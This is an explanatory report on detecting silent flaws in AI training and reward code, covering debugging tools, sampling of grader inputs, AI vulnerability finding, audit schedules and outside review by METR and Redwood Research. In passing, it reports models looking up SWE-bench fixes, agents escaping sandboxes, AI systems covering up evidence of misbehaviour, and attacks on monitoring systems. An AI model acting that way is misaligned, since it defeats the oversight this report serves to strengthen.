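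False alarms are more common when the rules are learned from examples that differ from the program under test. In one of the six new cases, rules learned from a small graph-based network produced 100 violations in a language model, and 48 were irrelevant. Of those irrelevant violations, 26 concerned a function that the language model did not use. Jiang and colleagues found such groups easy to dismiss, but a team that dismisses dozens of alarms a day may eventually overlook a real flaw.

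Checking 100 rules typically slowed training by less than 2%, although one toy model took 1.6 times as long. Learning the rules took up to 38 hours, but a team can do this before training starts. The experiments used servers with at most eight GPUs, so the slowdown on thousands of GPUs is unknown.

TrainCheck can follow only Python code, which excludes many of the fast routines that run on GPUs. It also stores fingerprints of large blocks of numbers instead of the numbers themselves, so it can check whether two blocks are identical but not whether either is right. If the example programs contain a flaw, TrainCheck may learn it as normal behaviour. The gradient-accumulation error affected several popular libraries at once, so official examples could easily have contained it.

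### Comparison with a trusted run

*TTrace* describes a way to check whether distributed training code computes the right numbers. An engineer runs a small model twice with the same starting weights and data, once on a single GPU with simple, trusted code and once with the distributed code. After one training step, a tool compares the intermediate results from each part of the model.

Two correct programs rarely give identical results, because computers round numbers and adding them in a different order changes the rounding. To measure the normal difference, TTrace runs the trusted version again with tiny random changes to its input and records how much the results change. It flags only differences much larger than that. The bugs examined in detail caused errors roughly 100 times as large as those from normal rounding.

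For one of these bugs, the loss curves of the correct and faulty programs took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of training, to differ by 3%. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. It can also help identify the faulty part of a model by giving each part the correct input, so that an error in one part does not spread to the next.

The trusted version has to fit on one GPU, so TTrace can miss a flaw that appears only in a very large model. It also misses a mistake that is in both versions, such as the same wrong formula for the loss, because the mistake produces no difference between them. A check before training cannot detect hardware faults that occur later.

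The same method works for other code that has a slower but simpler equivalent, such as the step that chooses tokens in Anthropic's serving system.

### Reading what the grader receives

These checks may miss a grader that has access to the chain of thought. Redwood Research suggests checking directly by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. To catch the flaw, the reader has to know that the samples should not contain the model's reasoning.

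If a fault affects a share p of episodes, the chance that n random samples include at least one affected episode is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Applied to the known cases, the formula gives:

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples reveal it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's larger error, in Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (OpenAI's error, in GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
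| 0.01% (upper limit for Anthropic's smaller error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

At two minutes a sample, 100 samples would take a little over three hours and 30,000 would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

Choosing the samples carefully can reduce the number needed. Redwood Research suggests concentrating some of them on especially influential parts of training, such as the end, where Anthropic's smaller error was most common. If all the affected episodes fell in the last tenth of training, 3,000 samples from that part would be enough.

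Sampling each environment separately would also help. Redwood Research guesses that such errors arise when many groups build environments in parallel and nobody is responsible for checking them all. If a lab had 500 environments, reading one sample from each would reveal any environment that always exposes the reasoning, even one that supplies only 0.01% of episodes.

A program could also search every grader input for passages from the model's reasoning. In a run of ten million episodes, a fault affecting 0.01% of them would trigger about 1,000 alarms. Some alarms would be false, because models sometimes repeat their reasoning in their answers, but a person could recognise the problem after reading only a few.

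Redwood Research concedes that a developer may not have a representative sample of its environments before training the first model with them. The check might then come too late for that model but still protect later ones. If Anthropic had caught its larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, the company might have kept the error out of Mythos Preview.

Redwood Research estimates that it would take a few hours to notice this particular error and another couple of person-weeks to set up a process that catches most faulty environments before training. These are an outsider's guesses, and they don't include the work of running the process afterwards. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of retraining a leading model.

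### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood Research also suggests changing only the model's reasoning in random transcripts and scoring them again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the reasoning is influencing the score. Unlike reading samples, this test distinguishes harmless access to the reasoning from access that affects the score.

Small influences are hard to detect this way. Suppose a grader marks transcripts out of ten, and its marks for the same transcript vary with a standard deviation of one point. A developer would need to score about 1,600 transcripts in both versions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.1 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a change of 0.01 points would take about 160,000.

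The smaller change is realistic. In its review of OpenAI's error, Redwood Research considers a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but changes its score by one point in 1% of cases. If those changes all went in the same direction, the average score would move by 0.01 points.

The result also depends on what the developer changes. If a grader marks a model down only for admitting that it cheated, rewording ordinary reasoning will not change the score. To expose this flaw, the developer would have to add an admission to some transcripts and remove it from others.

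### Scanning past runs

Once a developer understands a type of flaw, it can search its old training runs for other instances. OpenAI used this kind of search to find training runs that had scored models' reasoning. The search shows which models need another look and whether the faulty code is still in use, but it can't undo the training.

A scan depends on old records, so a developer that kept the final scores but not the grader's inputs may be unable to tell what information the grader received. A scan also finds only the type of flaw it was built for. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's detector may well prevent this mistake from recurring, but warns that developers also need ways to prevent similar mistakes that nobody has made yet.

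Finding an affected run does not show how much the flaw mattered. Redwood Research would have liked OpenAI to publish the average difference between rewards given with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of rewards during training. This would show roughly how much the reasoning influenced the reward.

### Which check suits which flaw?

The table pairs common types of flaw with the checks most likely to find them early. The pairings for reward code are based mainly on reasoning, because scanning past runs is the only one of those checks with a published result.

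| Type of flaw | Most suitable check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or memory error on unusual input | Fuzzing with sanitizers | Misses code it cannot reach and wrong results that cause no alarm |
| Missing training step, or copies of weights that should match but don't | Rules learned from healthy runs | May accept a flaw that the healthy examples share |
| Wrong calculation in distributed or optimised code | Comparison with a trusted run | Misses errors in both versions and errors that appear only at full scale |
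| Grader often receives text it should not see | Reading about 100 random inputs | Misses rare faults |
| Grader rarely receives such text | Automatic search of every input, or samples from every environment | False alarms when answers repeat the reasoning; one sample can miss an occasional fault |
| Reasoning influences the score | Changing only the reasoning | Needs very large samples to detect small effects |
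| Known type of flaw in finished runs | Scan of past runs | Needs old records and cannot find unfamiliar flaws |

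## Can AI find old flaws faster than it adds new ones?

AI models now find old flaws much faster than people can repair them, but nobody has shown that the total number of hidden flaws is falling. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 629. AI also writes a growing share of new code, and that code also has flaws. Most of the published finds are memory errors, which a tool can confirm automatically, while silent failures in training code are usually much harder to confirm.

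### Flaws that survived for decades

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how researchers used Anthropic's model to search for vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test suspected flaws, and wrote a report. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy filtered out trivial findings.

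The oldest flaw they describe had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. When packets go missing on a network connection, the receiving computer can report which later stretches of data arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. This was harmless in normal use, but an attacker could report a start about two billion bytes away from the real data and overflow the arithmetic for comparing positions. The start then counted as both below the gap and above all the data received so far. The code deleted the only gap in the list, tried to attach a new one to it, and crashed the machine.

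A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides this flaw. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

Years of fuzzing missed a flaw in the video library FFmpeg. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each frame from zero and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, but if a frame has 65,536, the last slice is also numbered 65,535, and the program writes outside its memory. The marker dates from 2003 and became dangerous in a 2010 reorganisation of the code, so the flaw is 16 or 23 years old, depending on which commit counts as its start. A fuzzer is very unlikely to produce such a frame by chance, but a reader of the code can notice that a slice can have the same number as the marker.

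Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The flaw let anyone on the network take full control of a machine running FreeBSD's file-sharing server.

Other AI tools have had similar successes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, used the company's code-analysis tool to find Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in Linux since 2017. The flaw, which gives an ordinary user full control of the machine, had been hidden for more than eight years. Antiy's *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration* says that the analyst and the AI divided the work, and rejects the idea that AI found the flaw automatically. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, the Linux security team received the report on 23 March 2026 and developers committed a patch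 nine days later, on 1 April.

These cases don't show how many such flaws remain or how often the models raise false alarms. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie compare Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel. The surge in fixes to older Linux code that Beale found in 2026 is better evidence of a broad effect.

### Did the model already know the FreeBSD flaw?

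Some critics argue that the model's training data already contained the answer to the FreeBSD problem. A patch from the 2000s to Kerberos, a system for verifying users on a network, is nearly identical to the one FreeBSD adopted in 2026, so the model may have matched the flaw to an earlier example.

This is a good objection to using the case as proof of original reasoning. It matters less for finding flaws sooner, because FreeBSD still had the flaw at least 17 years after the Kerberos patch. Many AI training programs contain known mistakes too. Researchers knew about the gradient-accumulation error in 2021, and PyTorch users probably knew about the repeated NumPy numbers by 2018, yet both remained in other people's code for years. A model trained on those reports could check a company's private code for the same mistakes. It would be much less able to find a mistake that nobody has published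 by recognizing it.

flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a blog post critical of Anthropic's claims, calls this kind of detection a commodity, and Schneier and Lie note that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models. If they are right, more developers can afford to search their own code.

### Project Glasswing's results

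Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and outsiders can follow only these scans in any detail.

The table combines figures from *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), the project's May update, with the latest counts on Anthropic's dashboard (2026). The May totals for reported and patched flaws come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

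| Stage | Rated high or critical, May | All severities, May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, so some reported flaws are not among the confirmed ones. It warns that the unchecked reports may contain false positives.

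People confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked, but they checked only 17% of the total and prioritized those that looked most serious, so the rate may be quite different for the rest. The 94.2% also includes real bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

The model's severity ratings have proved less reliable. In April, Carlini and colleagues found that expert contractors agreed exactly with 89% of its ratings in a sample of 198. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and gave only 62.4% of them either rating.

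### Why is finding no longer the slow part?

AI uses computing time to find a possible flaw, but people do most of the later work. A security firm has to reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, check for an existing fix and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to understand the flaw and design a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

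On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and about 6,000 reviews. By 2 November, there were almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews. The exact pace is uncertain because Anthropic updates its records in batches, but the backlog of unreviewed candidates is clearly growing.

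Real flaws in that backlog are still latent, and even confirmed flaws may be reported late. By November, the checking firms had passed only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report many of the others.

Companies can fix flaws faster in their own code. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports far more fixes in Anthropic's own systems than in all the open-source projects the company scanned. But "security issue" is a broad term, and the article doesn't specify how many of the 18,000 were coding errors or how long the repairs took.

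Companies can fall behind on fixes even when they own the code. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes Microsoft struggling to fix flaws as quickly as the model found them.

### Has Glasswing made a practical difference?

The security company VulnCheck doubts that AI can find old flaws faster than it adds new ones. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and finds that attackers have used only two of the flaws. It counts 217 flaws as fixed, only 15 more than in early September, although the number of candidate flaws had grown by nearly 12,000.

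KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) replies that the 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, whereas the dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. The dashboard also shows more growth since September. It showed 421 patched flaws at the time of VulnCheck's *anthropic glasswing receipts*, so the number rose by 208, not 15. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article with an advertisement. KIberblick also has an interest, since it runs a small AI scanning service.

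The number of flaws that attackers have used is a poor measure of success, since the aim is to repair flaws before anyone exploits them. The low patch rate is a more serious problem. Maintainers had patched 12% of reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. The patch rate for KIberblick's own service is 80%, but that covers only 120 findings in 15 projects, and the service checks each finding before reporting it.

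VulnCheck's strongest evidence concerns curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner, curl's maintainers decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones, and they had not yet assessed the other nine. So 24% of the assessed reports were valid, compared with the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. Some of the rejected reports may still describe ordinary bugs. The figures also measure different things, because Anthropic's scanner sends many reports without human review, which curl's maintainers then had to do themselves.

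### Catching flaws as they enter

Another approach is to check each commit when a developer writes it. Qu, whose Linux bug data appear throughout the earlier estimates, built VulnBERT, a tool that predicts whether a commit introduces a vulnerability. It combines CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, with 51 hand-designed signals, such as whether a commit adds code that raises a reference count but none that lowers it. Qu trained it on commits up to 2023 and tested it on commits from 2024.

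VulnBERT flagged 92.2% of the faulty commits and 1.2% of the sound ones. CodeBERT alone flagged 89.2% of the faulty commits but 48.1% of the sound ones, so the hand-designed signals and other refinements mainly reduced false alarms.

Qu also reports a precision of 98.7%, meaning that almost every flagged commit was faulty. Precision depends on how common faulty commits are, and this figure is consistent with the other two only if half the commits in the test set were faulty. The table applies VulnBERT's measured rates to 10,000 commits.

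| Share of commits that are faulty | Faulty commits flagged | Sound commits flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,610 | 60 | 98.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 922 | 108 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 92 | 119 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 120 | 7% |

The share of Linux commits that introduce a bug of any kind is probably closer to one in ten than one in a hundred. Qu found 11,090 bugs introduced in 2022. Assuming developers made about 80,000 commits that year, roughly one in seven was faulty, and at that rate precision would be about 93%.

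Serious silent flaws in training code are likely to be much rarer. If a developer makes 2,000 commits a month and two of them contain such a flaw, VulnBERT would flag about 26 commits, including the two faulty ones. This 7% precision is acceptable for choosing what to review, since reviewers would read 26 commits instead of 2,000, but it is far too low for blocking commits automatically.

VulnBERT might not flag those two commits at all. Qu warns that it cannot catch logic errors that leave no sign in the syntax, misses many flaws that span several files, and may not work outside Linux. In the earlier reward-code example, the faulty line used `tests_finished` instead of `tests_passed`. Both are valid names, and nothing about the line looks dangerous.

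Qu also reports that VulnBERT assigned a 72% risk to the commit that introduced the 19-year netfilter bug. That commit dates from 2006, so VulnBERT may have been trained on it.

### Can AI confirm a flaw in training code?

Memory errors suit AI search because a sanitizer can confirm them by crashing the program. Carlini and colleagues report that Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs they sent it after an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6. About two-thirds of the CVEs that Anthropic lists publicly are for reading or writing memory out of bounds, or using memory after the program has freed it.

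Models can also find flaws that everyday use would not reveal. In one of the listed CVEs, a decryption function in the encryption library wolfSSL did not verify the tag that shows whether anyone has tampered with a message. Genuine messages would still decrypt normally. Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that Claude also found protections that had been silently disabled.

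The wolfSSL flaw resembles a silent failure in training code, with one helpful difference. Everyone agrees that a decryption function must reject a forged message, so a forged message provides a clear test. For AI code, the difficulty of confirming a flaw depends on whether such a test exists:

| Flaw | How an AI model could confirm it | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Reward based on tests finished instead of passed | Submit a repair that fails every test and see whether it scores full marks | That the reward should depend on passing |
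| Gradient-accumulation error | Compare the loss with that of an undivided batch | That the two should match |
| Grader that can read the chain of thought | Put a distinctive phrase in the reasoning and look for it in the grader's input | That the developer wants to hide the reasoning |
| Reward for creature words | No simple test | Whether the developer would object to the resulting habit |

The first three tests need few resources, and an AI agent with access to the code could probably run them. Knowing what to test is harder. A grader that receives a full transcript works as a program, so a model could read its code without seeing a problem unless someone has written down the rule it breaks. Confirming the flaw also doesn't show how it affected a model, and finding that out may require another training run.

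Without a clear test, engineers have to sort real flaws from plausible false alarms, so the AI company would face the same bottleneck as Glasswing. Schneier and Lie add that language models work best on code like their training data, such as popular open-source projects, and less well on custom software. Private reward code is custom, although much of it relies on public libraries that models handle well.

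Anthropic reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026. A comparable benchmark for training code would need examples of silent failures with known causes, such as the 20 that Jiang and colleagues reproduced to test TrainCheck.

### When does the number of hidden flaws shrink?

The number of hidden flaws shrinks when developers remove more each month than they add. For that number to be lower in the long run, the mean lifetime of a flaw has to fall by a larger factor than the number of new flaws each month rises.

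The number of new flaws may be rising quickly because AI lets developers write much more code. Citing Anthropic's securities filing, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. No AI developer has published how many flaws per line its AI-written training code contains, so the effect on the number of new flaws is unknown.

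The table shows how different defect rates would affect the hypothetical developer that began by adding two silent flaws a month and had 98 in its code.

| Amount of new code | Flaws per line | New flaws a month | Mean lifetime that keeps the total at 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | 2 | 49 months |
| 10 times as much | As before | 20 | 4.9 months |
| 45 times as much | A tenth as many | 9 | 10.9 months |
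| 45 times as much | As before | 90 | 1.1 months |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for training code. Much of the extra code may be tests, internal tools and short experiments that never affect a released model. Developers may also replace AI-written code sooner, which removes some flaws before anyone finds them. But a model may miss the same kinds of mistakes when it reviews code as when it writes it.

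Repairs also add flaws, as Beale's Linux data showed, so a rush of hurried patches would put some back.

Faster searching helps only if engineers can keep up with the results. In the last row, the developer would have to remove 90 flaws a month to keep the total steady. If its engineers could confirm and repair only 20, and rewriting code removed none, the total would grow by 70 a month no matter how many flaws the AI found.

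## How often should code be audited, and by whom?

Quarterly audits would leave the average flaw hidden for just under two months if each audit caught 90% of the flaws present, but for eight and a half months if each caught only 30%. So besides auditing often, a developer needs to know how much its audits miss. Employees have to do most of the checking because outsiders rarely see training code. Outside reviewers have mostly examined companies' data, arguments and monitoring systems. Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but their pledge doesn't mention training code.

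### How long would a flaw last under regular audits?

Suppose engineers audit some code at regular intervals of length T, and each audit has the same chance q of catching any flaw in it. A flaw can enter at any time between two audits, so it waits T/2 on average for the first one. Catching it takes an average of 1/q audits, and each audit after the first adds another T:

mean lifetime = T/2 + (1/q − 1) × T = T × (1/q − 1/2)

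For quarterly audits that catch 30% of flaws, this is 3 × (3.33 − 0.5), or 8.5 months. The formula gives these lifetimes for other schedules:

| Time between audits | 30% caught each time | 60% caught each time | 90% caught each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.8 months | 1.2 months | 0.6 months |
| Three months | 8.5 months | 3.5 months | 1.8 months |
| One year | 34 months | 14 months | 7.3 months |

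A yearly audit that catches 90% of flaws is slightly better than a quarterly one that catches 30%. With a new model every two months, a flaw that lasts 8.5 months affects about four releases, and one that lasts eight weeks affects about one. The hypothetical developer that adds two silent flaws a month would have 17 in its code at any time if each lasted 8.5 months and about four if each lasted eight weeks, compared with 98 without audits.

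These figures assume that engineers repair a flaw as soon as they find it and that nobody finds one between audits. They also assume that each audit has the same chance of catching a flaw, even if earlier audits missed it, but this is often untrue.

### Why does repeating the same check help so little?

An auditor who misses a flaw because of an unlucky sample may catch it in the next audit. But if the checklist has no item on whether graders can read the model's reasoning, every audit that uses it will miss that flaw.

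Suppose a quarterly check always catches 30% of flaws and never catches the other 70%. The flaws it catches last 1.5 months on average. The rest last as long as they would without audits, which is 49 months if they resemble vulnerabilities in open-source software. The overall mean is about 35 months (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 49), four times the formula's answer.

Running this check twice as often would shorten the mean by only about a week, while adding a different check that catches half of the flaws this one cannot detect would cut it to about 18 months. Real audits fall between these extremes, but the formula underestimates how long flaws stay hidden whenever some are harder to find than others, as the Linux data suggest they are. A developer should therefore vary its auditors and methods, and when a flaw is found another way, it should investigate why its audits missed it.

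### Planting known faults

A developer can estimate what share of flaws its audits catch by planting faults in a copy of the code. For example, someone outside the audit team plants 20 faults, and the auditors search the copy without knowing where they are. If the auditors find 12, their catch rate is about 60%. If they also find nine real flaws, the code probably contained about 15 (9 / 0.6), so about six remain.

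Twenty faults give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. It could easily be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would put a fault's mean lifetime under quarterly audits between two and six months.

People also plant the faults they can imagine, and swapping two variable names is easier than imitating a misunderstanding between two teams about what a number means. Past mistakes are a better source, and an engineer can plant one by undoing its fix in the copy. Mistakes that were never made public are best for testing an AI auditor, which may have read about the public ones in training. The copy should also leave out the commit history, or the AI could look up the planted changes, as some models looked up the official fixes in SWE-bench.

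### Comparing two auditors

A developer can also estimate how much its auditors miss without planting anything. Suppose two people search the same code separately. Alice finds 20 flaws, Ben finds 15, and six are on both lists. Alice found six of Ben's 15 flaws, or 40%. If she is equally good at finding the rest, her 20 flaws are 40% of the total, so the total is 50:

estimated total = (Alice's flaws × Ben's flaws) / flaws found by both = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

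Together they found 29 different flaws (20 + 15 − 6), which leaves 21. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

The estimate depends heavily on how many flaws the lists share. It would be 75 with four shared flaws and about 38 with eight. False alarms inflate the estimate because they lengthen the lists without adding much to the overlap, so engineers need to confirm the findings before calculating it.

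The method assumes that Ben is no more likely to find the flaws Alice found than the ones she missed. Suppose the code contains 50 flaws, but both auditors were trained in the same way and can recognise only the same 25. Alice again finds 20 and Ben 15, but now they will have about 12 in common (20 × 15 / 25). The method therefore estimates a total of 25, which is the number of flaws that auditors with their training can recognise. Alice and Ben have found 23 different flaws, so they conclude that two remain, when the true number is 27.

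Two copies of one AI model could easily produce this error. Their lists will differ because a model's output varies from run to run, so the copies may look independent even if they tend to miss the same flaws. Redwood Research argues that current AI systems mainly try to do well in ways that training might check, and seem likely to miss mistakes such as accidentally scoring a model's reasoning. A second copy would probably miss them too. Models from different developers may be better, although they learn from much of the same public code.

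The estimate can also be too high. If one auditor focuses on reward code and the other on data pipelines, they will find few of the same flaws even if both are thorough.

Planted faults can reveal whether two auditors tend to miss the same things. Suppose each finds 12 of the same 20 planted faults and misses eight. If their misses were independent, they would have about three in common (8 × 8 / 20). If they have seven in common, the developer should not trust an estimate of the total number of faults based on how many both auditors found.

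### Four ways to organise the checks

A gate is a set of checks that code must pass before a training run can start, so it can stop a flaw before the flaw affects any model. If a gate has an independent 90% chance of catching a flaw each time, the flaw affects an average of 0.1 runs before it is caught. At 30%, the average is 2.3 runs. But a gate usually runs the same checks every time, so a flaw they can't detect can pass indefinitely. Gates also delay work, so a developer might use the full set of checks only for runs that could lead to a release.

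Continuous sampling means regularly reading random records from training while it is under way. An engineer could read five grader inputs a day in ten minutes. At that rate, a fault in 8% of episodes would first appear in the sample after an average of 2.5 days, a fault in 1.5% after 13 days, and a fault in 0.01% after 2,000 days, or five and a half years.

A developer that has kept reliable records can repeat a scan of past runs after every new discovery. One such scan revealed that OpenAI had scored its models' reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It wants companies to protect the tools that record their systems' actions as carefully as they protect other security-critical software.

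Outside review is the slowest of the four. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team spent about 27 person-weeks on the single question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not on whether its code works.

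| Arrangement | When it can find a flaw | Main cost | Evidence for finding flaws in training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate before each run | Before the flaw affects the run | Delays, plus a couple of person-weeks to build by Redwood Research's guess | Good results in researchers' tests on known errors |
| Continuous sampling | Within days for common faults, years for very rare ones | Minutes a day | Mainly arithmetic |
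| Scan of past runs | After the affected runs | Building a detector and keeping records | OpenAI found real errors |
| Outside review | After weeks or months | About 27 person-weeks for METR's assessment | No known case |

Gates and sampling are fast enough for everyday use, and a scan is the natural response when either one finds something new. Outside review is for testing whether a company's own checks work, since the company has an interest in believing that they do.

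### What can outside reviewers see?

OpenAI sent Redwood Research a draft of its report on accidentally scored reasoning. The reviewers struggled at first because the draft left out crucial information, and OpenAI then added answers to all of their most important questions. The review improved the public account, but OpenAI had already found the flaw, and Redwood Research reviewed the report without searching the code for other flaws.

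OpenAI also kept the scale of its reinforcement learning secret for commercial reasons. Redwood Research considers this the report's most important omission, because a tiny influence on the reward could matter in a very large run. It found the report very reasonable assuming the missing information favoured OpenAI, somewhat weaker if readers ignored claims made without evidence, and "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects OpenAI of choosing its evidence to reassure people.

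METR saw much more at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training, and test scores of unreleased models. The list does not include source code.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

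METR has criticised Anthropic despite redaction. In May, METR (2026) found that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

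METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between 28 October 2025 and 5 November 2026, an average of 93 days apart. Such a review probably has almost no chance of catching a flaw in training code. Reviewers can find weak reasoning in a written argument, but a mistake that the company hasn't noticed won't be in the argument. For example, METR published its review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March 2026, and 26 days later Anthropic disclosed the larger reward-code error, which had affected that model.

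Outsiders have had more success when they could test a system directly. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had also attacked OpenAI's monitoring system, with similar results. Both exercises covered the code that monitors AI agents, but not the code used to train them.

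### Independence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its November assessment, although Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

Free use of a company's models is a small favour to a reviewer, but it could mean that the same models both write the code and check it. An unpaid reviewer also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, because they need its permission to come back.

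### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic argues that malicious actors could use some of the information behind its safety work, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. It told METR that it made redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". People worried about a race to build more powerful AI might welcome such redactions. Training code may be even more sensitive than the data METR saw, because a competitor could run it and an attacker could search it for weaknesses.

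Every outsider with access is also a possible source of leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by code name. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

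*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated properly, and a company could get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Published details also let competitors copy safety methods that work, and bring in scientists who have less to gain from rapid development. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie.

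Planting faults in the code could partly resolve this conflict. An outside reviewer could choose the faults, watch the company's auditors search for them, and publish the catch rate without publishing any code. The reviewer would need to see enough of the code to choose realistic faults, but readers would learn how well the audits work, not just that the company does them.

### Do the new commitments and laws cover training code?

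SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House on dates for carrying out their September 2026 accord on AI. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

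The published wording does not mention training code. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 2026, quotes the White House as saying the auditors will "monitor model safety". The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and ensure that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That could easily include sandboxes like the ones OpenAI's agents escaped from. The description fits a reward function that reads the wrong field much less well, although an auditor could argue that judging a model's safety requires checking how the company trained it.

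More detailed expectations may follow from the White House task force, which has commissioned a report covering model control and accountability. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the group began a 120-day programme in mid-October, which would end around mid-February 2027.

Anthropic has gone further than the accord's published terms by starting to give a METR team what the company calls "employee-like access". Some employees can read the training code, so this arrangement could let an outsider audit it, depending on which employees' access METR receives and whether its staff have time.

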